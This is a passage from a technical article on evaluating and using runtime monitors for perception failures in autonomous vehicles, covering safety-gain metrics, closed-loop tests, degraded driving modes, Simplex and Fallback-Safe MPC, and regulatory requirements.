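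They reported that one network classified 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, but only 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. With 10,000 of each, it would make 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened versions. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened pictures and nothing else. It would therefore catch 88% of the network's errors (its recall), but only 45% of the pictures it rejected would be ones the network had misclassified (its precision).

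The researchers also compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations of dataset and network. The rankings depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting the network's errors or on detecting unfamiliar images. A box check, which raises an alarm when activations leave their usual range, clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one.

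Engineers normally fit a box check to all the training images, but the few that the network gets wrong stretch the boxes. Leaving those images out raised the average recall for errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision unchanged at 0.68.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Catching wrong answers is a better target, but an engineer also needs to know what the alarms cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. In their simplest form, for n images:

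safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n
residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n
availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 12 of those and 8 of the 80 it gets right. The safety gain is 0.12, from the 12 errors rejected. The residual hazard is 0.08, from the 8 errors missed, and the availability cost is also 0.08, from the 8 correct results rejected. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the error rate without a monitor, which is 0.20 here.

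The general form replaces right and wrong with consequences. Let S be a safety score for what happens after an image, and M a score for progress on the task. Averaged over all images:

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor)
availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

This version can include severity. If the monitor catches 60% of the 20 errors but only one of the 4 that would lead to a crash, it prevents a quarter of the crashes. An engineer who scores only crashes then gets a safety gain of 0.01 and a residual hazard of 0.03.

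Salvi and colleagues scored several monitors on street images in two ways. When they counted every missed object, a monitor that raised alarms at random had a safety gain of 0.20, slightly higher than the gains of two trained monitors (0.18 and 0.19). When they counted only missed cars stopped directly ahead, a neural network had the highest safety gain, 0.0048, but it rejected 77% of the images in which no such car was missed. Their own monitor had a safety gain of zero and by far the lowest availability cost, 0.03.

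The researchers argue that there was little safety left to gain because they had already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable. But a monitor with no safety gain is no better than no monitor, however rarely it interrupts. The comparison is also weak evidence because only about a dozen images had dangerous misses. Even when the researchers counted every missed object, the sum of gain and hazard ranged from 0.40 to 0.47 across monitors, although it should be the same for monitors tested on the same images.

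### The runway study

The runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues applied these measures to its ODD, OOD and OMS monitors. The OOD monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). The OMS monitor was a box check on the network's last layer before the output.

The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

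| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors removed about half the errors. The researchers point out that this is nearly the sum of their individual gains, so the monitors catch mostly different errors. But the three also rejected 31% of all images even though the network was right about them. About one rejection in four was correct, and rejecting images at random would have achieved most of the same gain. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection.

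The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions even when the network can handle them. Still, the researchers conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The ranking changed when they altered the images. They applied five corruptions at three strengths each, and tested only the OOD and OMS monitors because the ODD monitor doesn't examine the image. These are four of the 15 results:

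| Corruption | Error rate without a monitor | OOD: gain | OOD: cost | OMS: gain | OMS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

On the original images, the OMS monitor had almost the same gain as the OOD monitor at less than half the cost. On most of the corrupted images, the OOD monitor caught far more errors, often by rejecting nearly every image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. In heavy noise it rejected every image. The researchers consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare.

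In heavy noise, using the OMS monitor was worse than using no monitor, because it rejected 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that it examines the network's activations for each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway.

An engineer can't choose between these monitors without knowing how often each condition will occur. If heavy fog makes up 1% of landings, the results in fog should get 1% of the weight in the average. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images would produce a very different average.

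### Replaying scenarios with and without the monitor

Scores on separate images don't measure what happens after each image. In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what its sensors record in the following frames. The engineer runs each scenario from the same starting conditions, once with the monitor and once without, and compares the outcomes.

| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Result |
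|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Prevented crash |
| Crash | Crash | Missed or late alarm, or a response that failed |
| No crash | Intervention, no crash | Needless intervention |
| No crash | Crash | Crash caused by the intervention |

The last row requires traffic behind the car, because a needless stop on an empty road never causes a collision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows how to count finer events than crashes. It uses 155 simulated routes, with three versions of the traffic on each, and determines when the car needed to brake from the simulator's true positions. It then counts how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard for no reason.

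Faults are rare, so engineers inject them. To simulate fog, for example, software can delete each lidar point at distance d with a probability that grows with distance, so that the share remaining is:

P(d) = e^(−αd)

With α = 0.02 per meter, 82% of points at 10 m remain, but only 45% of those at 40 m do. The engineer can also vary when a fault starts and whether it partly clears, so that the monitor can't succeed just by being tuned to one fault sequence. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varies both.

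How much a monitor can improve safety in a test depends on which faults are tested. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a search for dangerous faults in the Apollo driving software. Electromagnetic interference in the lidar led to an average of 87 safety violations, rain on both the lens and the lidar led to 39, and mist led to 0.2. A monitor tested only in that mist would have almost no safety violations to prevent.

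Tests on recorded data are a poor way to identify dangerous faults. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied 72 alterations of camera images and lidar scans, first on recordings and then on a Volkswagen Passat driving down a 450 m street. Some camera alterations that looked mild on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others had a large effect on the recorded data but little on the driving. Detailed weather models were too slow to alter live sensor data, so the team had to replace them with simpler formulas.

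### What closed-loop tests have found

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran it 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly.

| How they scored the same monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
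|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first score shows that the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms, but the second shows that it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The scores differ because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each full run was 220 frames long, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame usually ended the run early.

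A car that could resume driving would lose less driving time. But the simulated car stopped from one frame to the next, so a real car might have avoided fewer than half the accidents. About eight runs contained an accident, so preventing half of them is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

A false alarm can also remove a safe option. In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone in an emergency looks for a safe place to land. If the monitor rejects a good landing zone, there may be no other, and the safety gain can be negative.

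Xiong and colleagues ran a much larger test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses recordings of real streets to create new camera images as the car moves. They used UniAD, which plans a path directly from sensor data, and made the car brake to a standstill when a monitor predicted a collision. They compared the simple rule with two learned monitors. One used only the planner's internal activations, and the other also used the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. They tested each version in 1,000 runs.

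| Scenario | Collisions, no monitor | Rule | Activations only | Activations and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The best monitor cut collisions by 63%, which is strong evidence that its alarms were useful. AUROC was again a poor guide to how many collisions a monitor would prevent. In the same simulator, the activations-only monitor prevented more collisions than the rule, although its AUROC was lower (0.78 versus 0.80). In head-on scenarios, it also prevented more than the third monitor, whose AUROC was 0.87.

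Every scenario in this simulator is dangerous, so the test can't measure needless braking. The researchers instead measured false alarms on recorded drives, using four planners. They grouped consecutive alarms into one event and counted the event as false if no dangerous plan occurred during it or in the next 3 seconds. With one false alarm every 2 minutes, the best monitor caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. One false alarm an hour would be a more realistic limit, but the recordings covered only 50 minutes of driving, which is too little to test it.

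These monitors check the plan but rely partly on the same perception as the planner. In 11% to 21% of the dangerous plans, the planner had not detected the object. At equal false alarm rates, the activations-only monitor caught a smaller share of these plans than of those where the planner had detected the object. In one simulated crash, it raised no alarm because UniAD had missed a bus directly ahead.

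### Counting only warnings that come in time

An alarm is useful only if the car can still act on it. The example car needs 54 m to stop, including the distance it travels while choosing a response and applying the brakes. An alarm 70 m from an obstacle leaves 0.8 seconds to spare. An alarm at 50 m comes 0.2 seconds too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. A test should record this margin for every alarm, along with the speed of any impact, because even a late alarm can make a crash less severe.

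*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when drivers will take over from automation, reports warning time and false alarms together. At one false alarm an hour, its best model predicted 28% of takeovers. The median earliest warning came 3 seconds before the takeover, the longest lead the test allowed. Reporting both measures is more informative than a single score because an engineer can compare each one with the car's requirements.

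### How many faults a test needs

If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches n independent faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and n = 300. Catching all 300 faults in a test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. When no faults are missed, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults without a miss.

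| Misses in 300 independent faults | Measured miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

If a fault occurs once in 100 hours of driving, collecting 300 faults takes 30,000 hours, so engineers rely on injected faults. The limit on the miss rate then applies only to the mixture of faults they injected. A test with 300 cases of glare doesn't measure how well the monitor works in fog. If a mixed test of 300 faults includes 20 cases of fog and the monitor catches all 20, its miss rate in fog could still be as high as 14%.

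The faults must also be independent. Thirty seconds of fog produces 300 frames at 10 frames a second, but it is only one fault. Xiong and colleagues therefore treated each street scene as one unit when they calculated margins of error. Their simulator produced 28,025 samples from only 14 scenes. For the activations-only monitor, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.63 to 0.88, a range that includes both weak and good performance.

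### Finding silent failures in fleet logs

After the car goes into service, the engineer can compare test results with what happens on the road. Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording the sensor data and labeling it later. They also advise repeating this periodically, because performance can decline as conditions change.

Recording everything takes a lot of storage. One uncompressed camera stream of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 10 frames a second takes up about 220 gigabytes an hour. A fleet that saves only the moments around alarms, crashes and driver interventions needs far less storage, but it loses most silent failures. If the car misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the sidewalk, there is no alarm or crash, and often no intervention, to trigger a recording.

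Labeling a random sample of frames avoids this bias but finds few faults. If a fault lasts 2 seconds and occurs once in 100 hours, it affects 20 frames in 3.6 million. A reviewer who labels 10,000 random frames has about a 5% chance of finding any of them.

Software can search more efficiently. It can use the same lidar and over-time comparisons that label training data for failure predictors, or run a larger network that is too slow for the car. Each search finds only some kinds of failure, and the overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one search finds 60 silent failures, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the first finds about half of all failures (20 of the second search's 40), so the total is about 120:

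total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain only 80 different failures, so about 40 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is probably too low, because both searches find obvious failures more easily and therefore overlap more than independent searches would. If every search misses a thin cable across the road, the failure may be recorded only after a car hits the cable, and only if someone recognizes perception as the cause.

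## Choosing between slowing, restricting and stopping

After a false alarm, slowing down delays the car much less than a two-minute stop. If the car slows from 20 to 13 m/s for 30 seconds, it loses about 10 seconds. But slowing down is not enough if the car can no longer detect anything ahead, so the system has to choose its response based on the fault.

### A small set of modes

An engineer can define a few modes and specify when the car enters and leaves each one. The list should be short because every change between modes needs testing. Six modes allow 30 different changes (6 × 5), and twelve allow 132. This is a workable set for the example car, with invented limits:

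| Mode | What the car does | When it can return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives at up to 20 m/s with all functions | |
| Slower | Limits its speed to suit its current sensing range | The range stays above 70 m for 5 seconds |
| Reduced function | Gives up maneuvers that need the impaired sensor | The sensor passes its checks again |
| Backup perception | Drives slowly using a simpler perception program | The main system agrees with the backup for 30 seconds |
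| Controlled stop | Brakes at up to 4 m/s² and stops in a chosen place | The cause is gone |
| Emergency stop | Brakes as hard as necessary | The cause is gone |

The next table matches alarms to modes. If several alarms are active, the car uses the most cautious mode any of them requires.

| Alarm | First response | If it persists or gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fog shortens the sensing range | Slower | Controlled stop |
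| Mud covers a side camera | Reduced function, with no lane changes toward that side | Slower |
| The image is unfamiliar, but all sensors agree | Slower | Backup perception |
| The failure predictor expects missed pedestrians | Slower | Backup perception |
| Camera frames are frozen or mistimed | Backup perception | Controlled stop |
| The lidar detects an obstacle in the lane and the camera doesn't | Slower, treating the obstacle as real | Emergency stop |
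| The car is about to leave its ODD | Controlled stop | Emergency stop |
| Camera and lidar both fail | Controlled stop | Emergency stop |

This design works only if the car diagnoses the problem correctly. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which switch modes once the car knows what has happened, from proactive methods, which plan for several possibilities before it knows. They found that engineers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively. The evidence that responses to unfamiliar inputs are safe comes mainly from tests, whereas responses to physical hazards often have formal guarantees. If an alarm could mean either a dirty lens or a real obstacle, the car should choose a response that is safe in both cases, such as braking gently while it collects more frames.

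### The safe speed for a shorter sensing range

In the slower mode, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can sense. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives:

v = a × ( √(T² + 2R/a) − T )

If fog cuts the sensing range R to 30 m, the total delay T is 1 second and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the safe speed is 5 × (√13 − 1), or about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

| Sensing range | Safe speed at 5 m/s² | Safe speed at 3 m/s² (slippery road) |
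|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 23.7 m/s | 19.1 m/s |
| 50 m | 17.9 m/s | 14.6 m/s |
| 30 m | 13.0 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| 20 m | 10.0 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 10 m | 6.2 m/s | 5.3 m/s |

These speeds assume stationary obstacles. On a narrow road where an oncoming car may be in the same lane, each car has to stop within half the visible distance. With 30 m of visibility, that lowers the safe speed to about 8 m/s.

The car also has to slow down soon enough. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s and has just seen 80 m of empty road when it enters the fog. If it immediately brakes at 2.5 m/s², it reaches 13 m/s after 46 m, and at every point along the way it could stop within the road it knows to be clear. If it brakes at a more comfortable 1 m/s², it can no longer do that after about 27 m.

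Regulators use a similar calculation. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's input, sets a minimum sensing range for each top speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². A car needs a range of 60 m for 80 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, these ranges leave only about half a second before the brakes must take hold. A car with a 150 m range that needs a full second to begin braking should stay below 123 km/h. The regulation also requires the system to lower its maximum speed when visibility or grip is worse than usual.

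### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switching rule monitors the car's state and gives control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the car safe. Safety depends on the simple controller and the switching rule, so the complex controller can contain a neural network that nobody fully understands.

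The switching rule protects only against the hazards it measures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests Simplex in 108 simulated drives with faulty high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a required checkpoint. Simplex responded to collision risks but detected none of the faulty commands, and the car completed 44% of its missions with or without it. A monitor that also checked whether the car could still complete its route raised the figure to 73%. These were planning faults, but a switching rule can miss perception faults in the same way.

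Basic Simplex assumes that the state estimate is accurate enough for both the switching rule and the simple controller. If the perception system overestimates the distance to a stopped truck, Simplex switches to the simple controller too late, and the safety filter between planner and brakes would also act too late. A proof that the simple controller works doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes the controller has the true distance.

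The simple controller therefore needs sensors unlikely to fail at the same time as the main perception system, or a task that requires very little sensing. One option is a separate radar that triggers the brakes. Another is to stop on road the car has already found to be clear, using only wheel speed and motion sensors to stay on course. If the car's heading is off by 1 degree, it drifts 0.7 m sideways over a 40 m stop. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it would stay in its lane on a straight road but have little margin for a curve.

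### A backup perception path

The Connected Dependability Cage, a monitoring design installed on a Volkswagen ID.3, has two levels of backup. At the first level, the software compares the outputs of the learned perception models and excludes any model whose output differs from the majority. At the second level, a separate anomaly monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. If it detects one, the car stops using any of the learned models and switches to a rule-based program.

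This program groups nearby lidar points into clusters and applies fixed rules to their sizes and shapes. A rectangle of the right size counts as a vehicle, and a cylinder counts as a pedestrian. The car can then drive on with restrictions or make a controlled stop.

The rules don't depend on training data, so they don't fail on unusual objects the way a neural network does. But they still depend on the lidar, so fog or a dirty sensor window can affect both the learned lidar model and its backup. Fixed sizes are also a weakness, because a person lying on the road doesn't look like an upright cylinder. For braking, it would be safer to treat any large enough cluster in the lane as an obstacle.

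A simple program may also need more lidar points to recognize an object. Suppose the lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 1 degree apart vertically. A standing person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall reflects about 15 pulses at 30 m but only 4 at 60 m. If the program needs at least 10 points to form a cluster, it can detect people up to about 37 m away. With a 1-second delay, the car can safely drive at up to about 15 m/s in this mode.

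The switch to the rule-based program is still untested, but Aslam and colleagues tested the anomaly monitor. When a person lay on the ground in the car's path, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model on data from that encounter, the monitor no longer flagged the scene as an anomaly. This shows that the car can collect useful training data, but success on a repeat of the same scene is weak evidence that the model would recognize people in other unusual positions.

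### Problems caused by switching

Switching between two safe modes can still create a hazard, most obviously through abrupt braking. UNECE's lane-keeping rules set a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² when the car brings itself to a stop, with exceptions for severe failures. From 20 m/s, stopping takes 50 m at 4 m/s², compared with 40 m at 5 m/s². With an 80 m sensing range, the longer stop cuts the time available to detect and respond to a fault from 2 seconds to 1.5.

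Standing passengers need even gentler braking. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles generally limit acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s² in vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, though an emergency can justify more. At that rate, a shuttle traveling at 20 m/s needs 83 m to stop, which is longer than its sensors' range if they are like the example car's.

The car can also misjudge how other road users are moving when it switches perception programs. Suppose the main system puts the car ahead at 32 m and the backup puts it at 30 m. If the controller treats these as consecutive measurements, the car ahead seems to have come 2 m closer in a tenth of a second, which is a closing speed of 20 m/s. The controller may then brake hard for no reason. To avoid this, the software should switch to the backup's own history of measurements instead of combining it with the main system's.

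The backup has such a history only if it was already running. If each of its distance measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a speed calculated from two frames has an error of about 1.4 m/s. With six frames, or half a second of data, the error falls to about 0.2 m/s. Running the backup all the time uses more computing power, but it avoids this delay and lets engineers compare the two systems during normal driving.

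Finally, a car near a threshold can keep switching between modes. At 20 m/s with a total delay of 1 second, the example car needs a 60 m sensing range. Suppose the true range in light fog is 62 m, and the car's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 3 m. The estimate then falls below 60 m in about a quarter of frames. If the errors are independent between frames and the car has a single limit at 60 m, it changes modes almost four times a second.

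### Hysteresis and minimum dwell times

Hysteresis means using different limits for entering and leaving a mode. The car might slow down when its estimated range drops below 60 m but return to normal only when the estimate exceeds 70 m. In the light fog, noise alone still pushes the estimate above 70 m about once every 26 seconds. Requiring the estimate to stay above 70 m for 5 seconds makes a mistaken return to normal extremely unlikely.

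A minimum dwell time is the shortest time the car must stay in a mode. A dwell time of 10 seconds in the slower mode would limit how often the car can speed up again. But with a single limit at 60 m, the car would still alternate between modes roughly every 10 seconds, so a dwell time works best with hysteresis. These delays should apply only when the car is returning to a less cautious mode, so that it can stop without waiting if a new fault requires it.

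In some cases, a car can confirm a problem before reacting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves. If such a car only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside, it can continue without going into a minimal risk condition. These cars drive at 30 km/h at most, so they travel no more than about 8 m during a second of uncertainty, compared with 20 m for the example car.

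### What the car should prove before returning to normal

When an alarm stops, that is only weak evidence that the fault is gone. In the simulated deer crossing, the alarm stopped while the camera and lidar were still failing to detect the deer. The car needs positive evidence that its perception works again.

A self-check in UNECE's rules is a good model. After the car starts, the system can confirm its performance by detecting at least one object at or beyond its declared sensing range. After fog, the example car could stay in a more cautious mode until it detects a mapped road sign more than 70 m away. If it is parked facing a wall, it can't run this test, so it would have to start slowly and speed up only as it confirms a longer range. After a camera fault, it could check that the camera's detections match the lidar's again. If the same fault returns several times on one trip, the car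 should probably stay in the more cautious mode until someone has inspected it.

Regulators set stricter conditions for resuming after a full stop. Under the EU rules on EUR-Lex, a fully automated vehicle can leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Under UNECE's stricter lane-keeping rules, the system switches off after the stop, a person has to move the car, and the driver can't use the system again until the car has been restarted. This is practical only because these cars always have a driver.

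### What standards and rules require

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Driving slowly is therefore a degraded mode, not a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system can rely on a person to take over, but a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition on its own. The standard doesn't set a braking limit or specify where to stop.

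ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the network behind a working camera misses a pedestrian. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they can choose the fallback. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken components. Aslam and colleagues point out that both standards assume complete specifications, which learned perception systems lack.

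Under UNECE's lane-keeping rules, the car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop. It can begin immediately after a severe failure, but a single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes driving unsafe. At 20 m/s, the car covers 200 m in those 10 seconds, so its remaining sensors must be good enough to keep driving.

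The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a stop "in the safest possible place." The vehicle must also enter a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of its ODD, and its system must recognize ODD conditions such as rain, snow, fog and light. For a fault that doesn't significantly affect performance, the rules require only a safe response, which allows slower and reduced modes.

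According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a supplement to the UN lane-keeping rules restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. These rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after launch than on fixed tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

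The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition," and reporting requirements were still under discussion shortly before the vote. In April 2026, SAE commented that the draft required manufacturers to report a failure to reach this condition but not a stop in an unsafe place, a term the draft didn't define. In the comment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE also noted that the draft didn't require reports of conflicts with other road users during the maneuver. If reports leave out stops in unsafe places, regulators could overestimate how well fallbacks work.

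### In the lane, on the shoulder or at the next exit

A car that stops in its lane needs the least perception but may be hit from behind. Driving to a safer place takes longer and requires more working sensors. The times below are for the example car, with an exit 3 km away and a speed of 13 m/s on the way there:

| Stopping place | Driving time | Perception the car still needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 5 seconds | The course of the lane and 50 m of clear road ahead |
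| On the shoulder | About 30 seconds | Also free space on the shoulder, and traffic beside and behind |
| After the next exit | About 4 minutes | Nearly everything needed for normal driving, including crossing traffic after the exit |

UNECE's lane-keeping rules allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its final maneuver. They also determine how far behind itself the car must be able to detect traffic. If it detects nobody, it has to assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond its sensing range. That vehicle should be able to avoid a collision by braking at no more than 3.7 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, and still leave a half-second gap. For a move toward the shoulder or a slower lane, this gives:

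rear range = 0.4Δv + Δv²/7.4 + 0.5v

Here v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. On a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, the rules assume the other vehicle is going 160 km/h in a traffic lane but much slower on the shoulder.

| Car's speed | Rear range to enter a slower traffic lane | Rear range to enter the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 100 m | 12 m |
| 10 m/s | 179 m | 26 m |

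A car that can detect traffic only 50 m behind it can reach the shoulder from the slow lane but can't leave the middle lane. Slowing down first makes the lane change harder because traffic behind the car catches up with it faster.

The best place to stop also depends on how badly perception has failed. As an invented example, let normal driving carry 1 unit of risk a minute. Help takes 20 minutes to arrive, during which a stopped car faces 50 units a minute in the lane, 5 on the shoulder and almost none after the exit. If driving with the fault carries r units a minute, the total risks are:

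in the lane = 0.08r + 1,000
on the shoulder = 0.5r + 100
after the exit = 4r

Driving to the exit is safest if r is below about 29, and stopping on the shoulder is safest from there up to about 2,200. Stopping in the lane is safest only above that, when the car is almost blind. On a city street with slow traffic, stopping in the lane would carry much less risk, so the car would choose it at a lower r. If perception might get worse on the way to the exit, the car should stay in the lane next to the shoulder so that it can still pull over.

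## Keeping a safe fallback within reach at every moment

A car has to keep a safe maneuver available before anything fails, for example by staying next to the shoulder. Even a perfect monitor can't prevent a crash if its alarm comes when no safe maneuver is left. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states in which every possible command leads to a failure. A fallback that starts inside this set is too late, so the normal planner has to keep the car out of it.

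Suppose the example car is approaching a railway crossing at 20 m/s when its camera, lidar and radar all fail. Its fallback is to stop using only wheel speed and motion sensors, anywhere except on the tracks. The crossing is 10 m wide and the car is 5 m long. The car can stop before the crossing if it is at least 40 m away, but if it is any closer, it has to drive across and stop with its front at least 15 m past the near edge. Before it gets closer than 40 m, it therefore needs to have seen that the next 55 m of road are clear.

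With a sensing range of 80 m, the car always has one of these two options. If fog cuts the range to 50 m, there is a 5 m stretch in which it can neither stop short nor count on clear road beyond the tracks. At 20 m/s this lasts a quarter of a second, but a fault in that quarter of a second leaves no safe response. Ignoring delays, the car avoids the gap if:

v²/(2a) + 15 ≤ R

With R = 50 m and a = 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 18.7 m/s. The car has to slow to this speed before it reaches the crossing, while all its sensors still work.

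### Recovery sets and surviving measurements

Sinha and colleagues built this kind of preparation into Fallback-Safe MPC (model predictive control), the controller they used for their taxiing aircraft. An MPC controller uses a model of the machine's physics to predict where different sequences of commands would lead over the next few seconds. It picks the best sequence that stays within the safety limits, executes only the first command, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. With 10 updates a second and a 4-second horizon, it plans 40 commands each time.

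The designer first lists the measurements that will still be correct after a perception fault:

y = g(x)

Here x is the machine's true state and y is the part of it that the remaining sensors measure. The designer then looks for a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe using only y. In symbols, a set X_R is a recovery set if:

f( x, π(y), w ) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every w in W

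The function f gives the machine's next state, and the recovery policy π is a fixed rule that chooses commands from y alone. The variable w is a disturbance such as wind, and W is the set of all disturbances the designer allows for. Once the machine is in the recovery set, no disturbance in W can push it out.

| Machine | What the fault removes | What survives | Recovery set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crossing a road | Position | Tilt and velocity | Landed beside the road |
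| Drone coming in to land | Position | Tilt and velocity | High enough to keep climbing |
| Taxiing aircraft | Heading and distance from the centerline | Speed | Stopped on the runway |

A drone on the ground needs no position estimate to avoid flying into something. For cars, Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only wheel speed and the steering angle, which Jonasson and colleagues validated in 2020.

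### Two plans that share their first command

At each step, Fallback-Safe MPC works as follows:

1. Take the estimated state and assume that its error is within the tolerated set E.
2. Compute a normal plan toward the goal and a fallback plan that uses only the surviving measurements.
3. Calculate every state the machine could reach at each step of the fallback, given the tolerated errors and the allowed disturbances. All of these states must be within the safety limits, and all the final ones must be in the recovery set.
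4. Make both plans start with the same command, and execute it.
5. If there is no alarm at the next step, start again. If there is one, follow the rest of the fallback computed one step earlier, then switch to the recovery policy.

The plans share their first command, so the machine follows both until the next step. It uses the earlier fallback because the newest estimate may be faulty. The earlier plan started from an estimate that was still good, and from then on it needs only the sensors that still work.

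The controller optimizes the normal plan and requires only that a fallback exists. On an empty road with wide shoulders, this requirement may not change the plan. It matters near the railway crossing, where the best normal plan would otherwise pass through a point with no fallback.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

The theorem guarantees that the machine stays within its safety limits at all times, including after the alarm, if the planner finds a solution at the start, no alarm is raised then, and e(t) is in E at every step before the alarm.

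The proof reuses the old fallback. If the machine has a valid fallback at one step, then at the next step the rest of that fallback, followed by one command from the recovery policy, is also valid. So once the planner has a valid fallback, it will always have one, even if it finds nothing better.

This argument requires both the true and estimated states to stay in the recovery set. That can fail when a drone has landed at the edge of a road, because a small error can put its estimated position on the road. Sinha and colleagues therefore also triggered the fallback whenever the planner found no solution, and they reported that this caused no problems in their simulations.

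The method depends on four conditions that are harder to meet:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| No perception fault goes undetected before the alarm | The monitor misses a fault or reacts a few frames late |
| The surviving sensors are correct | The wheels lock on ice, so wheel speed reads zero while the car slides |
| Disturbances stay within known bounds | A gust is stronger than any the designer allowed for |
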